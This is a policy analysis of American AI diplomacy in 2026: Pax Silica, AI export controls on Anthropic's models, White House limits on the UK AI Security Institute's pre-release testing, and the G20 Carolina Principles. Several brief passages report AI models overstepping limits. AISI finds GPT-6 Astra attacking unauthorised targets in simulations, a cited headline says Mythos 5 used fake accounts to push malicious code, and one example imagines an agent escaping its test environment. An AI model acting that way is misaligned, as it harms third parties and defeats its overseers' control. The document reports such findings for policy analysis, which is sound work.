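The AI supply chain starts with minerals such as gallium and the rare earths. Australia and Kazakhstan have large deposits of several, but China refines most of the world's supply. Chipmakers then need machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and other tools. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC manufactures the best of them, mainly in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that the chips need. Data centres house the chips and require cheap electricity and a lot of money. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can offer both. Developers train and run models in the data centres, and the strongest models are American or Chinese.

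The United States needs its allies for hardware, and they need American chip designs and models. All of them have reason to worry about mineral supplies, because China restricted exports of several minerals during its tariff war with Trump.

### What the members agreed

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers. The pact's members plan to work together on investment security, data centres, fibre-optic cables and responses to dumping and overcapacity. Dumping and overcapacity are common complaints about China, which the declaration does not name. Most of its sentences start with phrases such as "we believe", "we seek" or "we intend", and it sets no deadlines, budgets or penalties.

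Pax Silica's members agreed to less on export controls than Washington wanted. In its Action Plan, the White House had asked allies to adopt American controls on chips and chipmaking tools. The members recognise only "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", so the Netherlands can still decide for itself which ASML machines to license for China.

Pax Silica's members also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but this guarantees little. The EU joined in June 2026, the same month that American export controls cut Europe off from Anthropic's newest models. The members did not mention domestic AI regulation.

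| Date | New members |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February 2026 | India |
| June 2026 | EU, Germany, Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama |
| Other dates to November 2026 | Finland, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, El Salvador, Paraguay, Philippines |

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the seven founding members, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports who joined at the June summit in Washington. Canada and Taiwan are only observers. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, notes that critics have called the pact unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since Canada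 and Mexico are not members. Bean still considers it the best available forum for an aim that both American parties share.

Indian newspapers mostly presented the pact as a semiconductor club, and some observers thought its members could deny chips to outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, points out that the State Department had always described it as more about AI than chips. This raises the question of whether members would also face pressure over their AI laws.

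### The statement on "pro-growth" regulation

Washington addressed AI regulation in June 2026, in a separate text that countries could sign without joining Pax Silica. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, 35 signatories supported policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and said they aimed to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They also planned to explore jointly exporting "our AI stack", from chips to applications.

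MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, presented it in much the same way, according to the news agency IANS's report *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). But the signatories did not mention strict regulation, and they wanted AI to be "secure and trusted". Nearly every government describes its own rules as good for innovation. South Korea's ministers could describe their AI Basic Act that way, and Britain's ministers could say the same of the cyber bill. A government could therefore sign without giving up a planned law.

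The statement is still useful to Washington. An American diplomat who objects to an ally's draft law can now cite the statement the ally signed, as diplomats do with summit declarations.

### A demand to choose sides

Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of the minerals used in advanced chips, joined Pax Silica in June and then joined China's rival AI framework. In response, the State Department drafted a letter, which Reuters obtained in August. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, American officials planned to tell the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not belong to both camps. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote, and they called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment rather than a "membership subscription".

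Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first. The draft shows that they cared about keeping partners out of a Chinese organisation, and Stanciuc reports no request to weaken an AI law. They also evidently thought that Kazakhstan's signature had not committed it to much, or they would not have needed to write.

### The San Francisco Declaration

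On 15 November 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States and nine partners signed a second Pax Silica text. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The ten signatories are the same governments that had joined Pax Silica by February. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

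*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), published by the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, gives the fullest account of what the declaration added. The ten governments proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. They also addressed economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology. Such a transfer would occur if, for example, a trader in a member country bought restricted chips and resold them in China. The governments left open how the groups would work and what funding they would have.

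The working groups give officials a forum for turning general aims into matching procedures, which the first declaration did not provide. American officials are most likely to raise an ally's AI law in the innovation policy group. The technology security group will have a harder task because neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed. Making the most advanced chips requires ASML's machines and, in most cases, TSMC's factories.

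### Money and projects

The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Congress has to appropriate the money before officials can commit it and pay it out. Bureaucracy Times searched public records and could not establish that any of these steps had happened.

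The most developed project is a customs platform. According to Bean, it will start in Panama because of the canal's importance and the country's closeness to the United States. The operator would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to compare cargo lists with customs declarations, and speed up shipments it considered low-risk. The State Department offered up to $50 million and invited bids on 12 August, with a deadline eight days later, but the official listing put the total funding at $0. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner by mid-November.

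Bean notes that the shipping data could help enforce export controls. If so, the platform might do more to spread American policy than either declaration. A shipping company that wanted its cargo to clear Panama quickly would have to meet the platform's conditions, even if its own government had not adopted American controls.

In the Philippines, the planned projects include an industrial hub of about 4,000 acres. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people were protesting against the hub when the ten governments met in San Francisco. Signing a declaration had required very little of the Philippine government, but giving up land is a much larger commitment. Bean found few tangible results anywhere in the months after the June summit, and no clear partnerships with companies.

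### How the American AI Exports Program works

The United States is using Pax Silica to secure supplies and the American AI Exports Program to sell its AI abroad. Trump ordered the program in July 2025, on the day the Action Plan was released, and the Commerce Department runs it. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, explains the rules.

Companies first form a consortium that can deliver a complete package. It has five layers:

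- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines, which collect and prepare data for the models
- AI models
- cybersecurity
- applications for particular industries or uses

At least 51% of the value of a consortium's hardware should be American-made, and its models should come from companies that Americans own and control. Chinese companies cannot take part, and consortia cannot use Chinese open models such as DeepSeek or Qwen.

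Companies from allied countries can join, but normally cannot be the lead supplier of hardware or models. The Commerce Department can make an exception for a "national champion" in its home market. Mistral could supply the model in a package for France, for example, if American companies supplied the other main layers. It could not use the exception to be the lead model supplier in a package for Kenya. The exception therefore protects an ally's company in its home market but does not help it compete with American developers abroad.

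The department then decides which consortia serve the national interest, and it has published no scoring criteria. It took proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and was supposed to decide on each within 60 days, according to America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a paper from a think tank that former Trump officials founded. Successful consortia become eligible for three kinds of help:

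- finance, through bodies such as the Export-Import Bank, which supports foreign purchases of American goods, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad
- preferential treatment when they apply for export licences
- diplomatic help, such as introductions to foreign governments

The institute adds that diplomats might discourage "burdensome foreign regulation", which would connect the sale of American AI directly to an ally's laws. However, the institute advocates for the programme and describes only what the support may include.

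By 20 August 2026 the programme had produced no sales, and GPPi was still waiting to learn which consortia the department had chosen. The programme had received 78 applications, which officials said exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico that the number was far lower than expected. American companies were already selling AI abroad without help, as the £31 billion of investment announced in Britain in September 2025 showed. GPPi warns that the administration could claim credit for sales that would have happened anyway, which would also make the programme's influence on allies look larger than it is.

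### Do American standards come with American products?

The Action Plan sought to spread American standards as well as American technology through exports, and for technical standards this is plausible. If a health ministry bought a full package for its hospitals, American companies would decide how the system stores records and checks users' identities, and which questions the model refuses to answer. Every later supplier would have to fit in with these choices, and after a few years the ministry might have to rebuild much of the system to move away from the package.

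American law is much less likely to come with the package. European governments and companies relied on American software and cloud services for decades, and the EU still passed its privacy law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. An American model sold to a French hospital has to meet the same European rules as a French model. GPPi also doesn't describe any condition that would require a buyer to change its laws.

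Dependence is more likely to affect enforcement. A regulator may hesitate to order a model off the market if hospitals and tax offices rely on it. GPPi also suggests that Washington could make access to restricted technology conditional on buying American products for every part of the package, or offer concessions on other issues to governments that choose American suppliers. That would be coercion, but there is no evidence that Washington had used the programme this way by August 2026, and GPPi thinks it equally possible that the administration had no coherent plan for it.

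### Signing as a hedge

Some governments joined Pax Silica while funding their own technology. A government hedges when it accepts a partner's offer but also spends money to limit its losses if the partner becomes unreliable.

The EU is the clearest example among the members. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), published on the day the EU joined, presents international cooperation as a contribution to "the EU's tech sovereignty". The Commission also pointed out that it had just adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, with a second Chips Act to make Europe's semiconductor supply more resilient. It evidently saw no contradiction between joining an American pact and trying to depend less on others.

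Britain, a founding member of Pax Silica, had set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. That September, a group of companies, most of them American, announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, about sixty times as much. Even if those companies build only a small part of what they announced, they will own most of Britain's new AI infrastructure.

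The hedge is also weak because it depends on American chips. Isambard-AI, the British government's most powerful AI supercomputer, runs on Nvidia chips, and so does Jupiter, its European counterpart in Germany. Owning the computer protects a government if a cloud company raises prices or cuts off service, but not if the United States stops exporting the next generation of chips.

Some of this spending is also probably not a hedge against Washington. The EU passed its first Chips Act in 2023, after a worldwide shortage and while Biden was president, and Europe depends most on factories in Taiwan for its advanced chips. Joining a pact to secure minerals and subsidizing chip factories can serve the same purpose. Canada is a better example of hedging against the United States, because its government wrote openly about depending too much on foreign powers and it has stayed outside the pact as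 an observer.

The two arguments are partly compatible. Allies can adopt American technical standards through what they buy and still spend enough on their own capacity to keep some choice. Judging by the amounts, Britain at least has spent only enough to keep a little choice.

### What the signatures changed

Members gained a forum, five planned working groups and a few early-stage projects. No government is known to have changed an AI law to join.

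Joining Pax Silica moved allies towards the American position on supply chains and on reducing dependence on China. The evidence is mixed on buying American technology, because several members were also paying for alternatives. The only movement on regulation was in the wording of the June statement.

The United States clearly brought about the pact, since it wrote the invitation, hosted the meetings and offered investment and access to technology. But its partners had their own reasons to accept. China's control of minerals threatened Japanese and German manufacturers whoever was US president, and a pact on this subject might have attracted many of the same members under Biden.

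Neither declaration binds its signatories. If the Exports Program produces sales, it could eventually tie allies to the United States more firmly than Pax Silica does, because purchases are harder to undo.

Membership in Pax Silica is a very poor predictor of how a country regulates AI. The EU, which has the strictest AI law of any member, and Japan, whose law contains no fines, both belong. In September 2026, three months after the Commission and the Netherlands joined, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The US government had opposed both ideas for the previous year and a half.

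## US control over allies' access to frontier models

Members of Pax Silica promised to try to give trusted partners access to AI technology. In June 2026, while more governments were joining, the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two of the strongest American models. Three months later, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US officials had tested them. Washington acted through the companies in both cases, so it did not need any allied government to agree.

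### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards to block dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had looser safeguards, and only approved organisations could use it. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to either version.

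Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards to the underlying model's hacking abilities.

Export controls usually apply to a published list of products, whoever sells them. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular items. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers he cited. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in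 countries such as China and Russia.

The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A rule from January 2025 covered only model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it. Lutnick also counted remote use as an export. When someone abroad uses Fable, the model stays on the company's servers and the user receives only text. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if nobody handed over the technology or the source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

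The rule applied to every foreigner, which was its most important feature for allies. A British official needed the same licence as a Russian one, and so did Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it worldwide. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

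### Why Anthropic shut off everyone

Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. It had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and internet companies rarely know their users' citizenship. That evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. It believed the jailbreak worked only in one narrow case and that the same technique would get similar help from rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Lutnick had not restricted. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

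Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This could explain why only Anthropic received an order. But the White House also restricted an OpenAI model that month, so officials were probably worried about the technology as well. Under either explanation, the allies were not the target. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China also wanted to ban Britain from using the best American models.

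### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 only, exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model. The German government still could not, although a German engineer at an exempt American power company could.

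The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also announced that it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

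Lutnick thus gave up the controls but gained influence over Anthropic's future releases. The commitments contained no guarantee for foreign users, and allies could not know what change in circumstances might bring the controls back.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The White House asked, but did not order, OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. A source told CNN that officials wanted OpenAI to release it only to a small number of government-approved partners (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced a release to a small group whose participation it had "shared with the government". It called this a short-term step towards a wider release.

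OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in writing that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump's executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that, according to OpenAI executives, no such framework existed yet. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic had to withdraw its best models overnight, two weeks earlier, so fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation.

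It remained unclear who made the final decision. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told CNBC in July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early partners. An administration official denied this in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The denial may be legally correct, but in practice a foreign ministry seeking early access would have had to persuade both the company and the White House.

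### How allies responded

The European Commission responded by seeking more access. On 1 July its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Anthropic had planned to extend the programme to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Regnier said the EU could meanwhile use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model. A second supplier would help the EU if Anthropic refused it access, but not if Washington restricted both companies, as it had just done.

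An EU delegation was in the United States that week to plan the proposed technology dialogue, which both sides expected to cover frontier models. American officials could use the talks to offer access in exchange for gentler regulation. Regnier said in advance that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", and a month later the Commission did not delay its enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

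The United Arab Emirates, a Pax Silica member, wanted to join the American process. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included so that everyone applied "similar standards in controlling such technologies", instead of having standards imposed on them. An ally that adopted American controls in return for a say in them would be fully aligning its policy with Washington's. However, there is no evidence that Washington accepted Sharaf's request.

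By contrast, some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off models a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. Britain had a further reason for concern because Lutnick's letter, as worded, covered every foreigner and so would also have barred AISI's British staff from testing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence.

### The model that AISI did not receive

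AISI could test only the models that developers volunteered. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again two versions of one model, without first giving the model to AISI. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), an article based on Financial Times reporting, this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

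Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

Anthropic had time for outside testing. It gave METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, access for ten business days before the release. METR studied whether the model could automate AI research, and relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied. Its work was therefore a poor substitute for AISI's, which covers hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two versions as having the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model the company had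 released. After the release, AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but that version's safeguards block many of the requests its tests require.

OpenAI treated the institute differently in the same week. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. In simulations, the model attacked unauthorized targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI published these findings when its American counterpart had stopped publishing its own safety reports. By keeping a model from AISI, Washington may therefore also lose useful evidence.

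### Questions in Parliament

On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about the withheld model at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer. In the remarks quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he did not criticise Anthropic or mention Washington. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and pointed to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra.

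MPs also had difficulty questioning the institute itself. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members were away. His letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), does not mention access to models, but without a meeting the committee was badly placed to find out what the institute had lost.

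### The American request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

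Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is plausible because a model that finds unknown software flaws gives whoever has it first an advantage. It also matches the June executive order, under which the US government sees a model before trusted partners do. But American officials were treating the testing body of Britain, a close intelligence ally, like any other partner that could wait. A senior official told Politico that the models came from American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

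If so, officials applied the policy unevenly, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. The officials may have finished their own review of that model in time. Anthropic also had a stronger reason than OpenAI to comply, because it had promised in June to cooperate on protocols for future models and Lutnick could reimpose the controls.

It is uncertain how many models AISI missed. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to these models, but only the Mythos 5.1 case is well established.

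### The reversal and the evidence since

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its ban. AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied privately, according to the report, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters story based on the same report. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by the time its story was published.

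Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The date is hard to accept because Anthropic released that model on 1 September, so any pre-release testing would have taken place mostly in August. Either the White House made its request earlier, or Anthropic had another reason for leaving AISI out. Politico described a request, and no legal order has become public.

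AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, reports that these two newer OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI tested them with their safeguards against hacking switched off, which ordinary customers cannot normally do, so OpenAI was probably still cooperating. But the report came out after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it does not prove that AISI had the model before then. It is also no evidence about Anthropic, because AISI wrote that it expected to test other developers' models in future.

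XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests that by late October AISI had assessed Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum is a minor technology site, and its article does not show that AISI tested the models before their release.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release | Well documented: AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access, and Anthropic said that only US organisations had the model |
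| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Documented by AISI and the Cabinet Office |
| The White House asked developers to hold models back | Unnamed American and British officials |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | An inference from the company's wording and the press reports |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph's report, without public confirmation from the White House |
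| AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra | Documented by AISI, but not shown to have been before release |

### What dependence made allies do

AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 when Britain had no AI law, and reportedly regained it while ministers were preparing the cybersecurity bill's clause on AI companies. These events did not bear out the fear of an anonymous Labour MP, in February 2025, that enthusiasm for regulation would lead to AISI losing its access.

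Washington was able to interrupt the testing because it was voluntary. If Britain had required developers to submit a model before selling it there, Anthropic would have had to choose between complying with the White House's request and selling the model in Britain. Even then, the law might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not yet offering outside the United States. The European Commission has legal powers to examine models but could face the same difficulty with a model that a developer keeps out of Europe.

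The two restrictions also affected Americans differently. In June Anthropic's American customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, which gave Lutnick a domestic reason to settle quickly. In September American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 while British testers waited. If developers get better at separating foreign users from American ones, Washington will be able to restrict allies for longer without angering American businesses.

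Such restrictions give allies a reason to build their own capacity. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". Bhadelia has an interest in saying this because Cohere sells an alternative to American models. The restrictions strengthened the case for allied spending on domestic AI but did not start it. Canada's sovereignty strategy came out eight days before Lutnick's letter, and Britain had funded its Sovereign AI Unit the year before.

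Open models are a cheaper form of protection. Once a government has downloaded one to its own computers, nobody can switch it off. But an open model cannot replace AISI's early access to closed models, which attackers may use against British hospitals and power companies.

### Did the restrictions change allied policy?

Allies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 18 days, and AISI missed at least one pre-release test. There is no evidence that an ally changed an AI law to regain access. The biggest policy change was in the United States, where the government claimed the power to license foreigners' use of an AI model.

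Allies did not move towards the US position on regulation, and Britain and the EU both continued with rules that the administration opposed. The Emirati request would have brought one partner closer to Washington on controlling access. American policy was also inconsistent. In June Trump adopted a form of the pre-release testing that Britain pioneered, but within three months his officials were reportedly obstructing Britain's own tests.

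The United States caused the loss of access in June and probably caused AISI's loss in September, although the second conclusion depends on unnamed officials. Both episodes show American power over companies more clearly than influence over allied governments. Britain responded by lobbying to regain access, and what Narayan offered in return, if anything, is not public.

Lutnick's letter legally bound Anthropic until he withdrew it, but the September request apparently wasn't binding. Neither required an allied government to do anything. AISI has no published guarantee of access, so the White House could make the same request again when the next model is ready.

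## The G20's Carolina Principles and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The United States won its widest agreement on technology policy on 2 September 2026, when G20 ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles, which it had proposed. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and includes China and Russia as well as the largest American allies. Less than three weeks later, Andy Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common global standards for safe AI, which the United States opposed. The Carolina Principles could be cited as evidence that allies are converging on the US-led approach, and the British plan as a reason to doubt it.

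### The meeting in Chapel Hill

The G20 issued its previous declaration at a November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which the United States did not attend. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reported that the leaders there treated AI mainly as a means of inclusive and sustainable development, and warned that the United States risked losing out by its absence. The United States then held the G20 presidency for 2026 and could set the agenda.

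Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, hosted the G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

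Lutnick announced at the end that every member had endorsed the principles, which are not binding. Leaders were due to adopt them formally in December at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star.

### What the ministers agreed

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* contains 24 aims in three parts, which follow a technology from research, through testing and sale, to widespread use. None of the aims mentions AI. The ministers wrote about "emerging technologies" in general, so the aims also apply to quantum computers or new medical devices. The word "safety" does not appear either, although the ministers want technology to be secure and trustworthy.

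Most of the first two parts concerns money and speed, and few governments would object to these measures. The ministers aim to simplify research grants, attract private investment and use government purchases to create early markets. They also support regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under official supervision while the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules.

Most of the aims on regulation are in the third part. The ministers want to apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies "where appropriate". Under this approach, the medical device regulator would check an AI system that reads X-rays, and the banking regulator would check one that approves loans. Both regulators already understand their field and can punish companies that break the rules.

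New regulation should concentrate on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and fill gaps without duplicating protections. Each government decides for itself what is novel, so this is less restrictive than it sounds. Frontier models are a good candidate. If an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test environment before anyone has sold it to a hospital or a bank, no sector regulator is clearly responsible.

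The ministers also say governments should consider the losses from delayed or forgone adoption. For example, a regulator that spends an extra year checking an AI tool for reading scans would have to count the cancers doctors miss during that year as well as the mistakes the check might prevent. The ministers are right that caution has drawbacks, but they list these losses "among other factors" and give them no particular weight.

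Another aim is to update existing rules when new evidence shows that they no longer suit the technology. Washington presumably had outdated restrictions in mind, but the wording also allows a government to use such evidence to tighten its rules.

Two general clauses in the preamble weaken everything after them. Under one, members should apply the principles "in a flexible manner", according to their own laws and circumstances. Under the other, they should write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over these technologies, though they may still take part in international discussions. The sovereignty clause comes closest to the American position on global rules, but it also protects any national law that Washington dislikes.

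### The clause that is not there

The published principles contain no clause against creating new AI regulators. Bloomberg, however, reported that they call on G20 countries to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance", and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* made the same claim in its headline.

The ministers expressed a preference for existing legal frameworks, and a government that relies on those will usually rely on existing regulators too. But this preference does not rule out new bodies. A country could decide that no existing regulator understands frontier models, set up a new one with a narrow remit, and still follow the principles.

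The clause is not in the accompanying G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement either. It discusses AI at length under six headings, including public services, workers' skills, copyright and supply chains. On regulation, the statement mostly repeats the principles, and the ministers aim only to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" them.

Some of its other passages are closer to American policy. The ministers affirm that consumers will choose between AI models "through free market competition". They want to remove "unnecessary data localization mandates". American technology companies have long complained about such mandates, which make companies store data inside a country. Yet the ministers also acknowledge the G20's earlier AI principles, support "risk-based approaches" and promise to respect privacy and data protection, all of which would also fit European policy.

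The reporters may have relied on what American officials said they wanted before the meeting, or an early draft may have contained the clause until other governments had it removed. Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell which. Either way, the United States publicly announced a specific demand and the agreed text did not include it. The press therefore reported a concession that Washington's partners had not made, at least in writing.

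### What can a text prove if Beijing and Brussels both accept it?

The claim of unanimity rests on Lutnick's account. The ministers wrote only on behalf of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and did not list the countries. Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, which may explain the wording. But the EU and China took part, and Bloomberg reported that China and Russia backed the text.

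A signature is evidence of convergence only if a government that had not converged would have refused to sign. The EU is a useful test because it has the strictest AI law of any G20 member. The Commission can say that its duties for general-purpose models address a new problem and that its high-risk rules build on existing product safety law. It can even cite the Digital Omnibus, which removed some duplicate duties for machinery, as an example of the principles in practice. But the EU passed the Omnibus in June, so the principles did not cause it.

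China can keep its binding rules for chatbots too. TechRepublic called China's agreement tactical and argued that both superpowers benefit from weak outside controls on their developers. A simpler reason is that the American proposal included a sovereignty clause, and the Chinese government has long argued that each state should govern technology within its own borders.

Relations between the United States and China were poor that week. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had called American AI models "distorted" and accused Washington of using safety limits to control the technology. Tanner and colleagues had described a widening divide between the two countries at the summer's AI summits. If the principles could attract both governments even then, they are unlikely to have required either to give up anything important.

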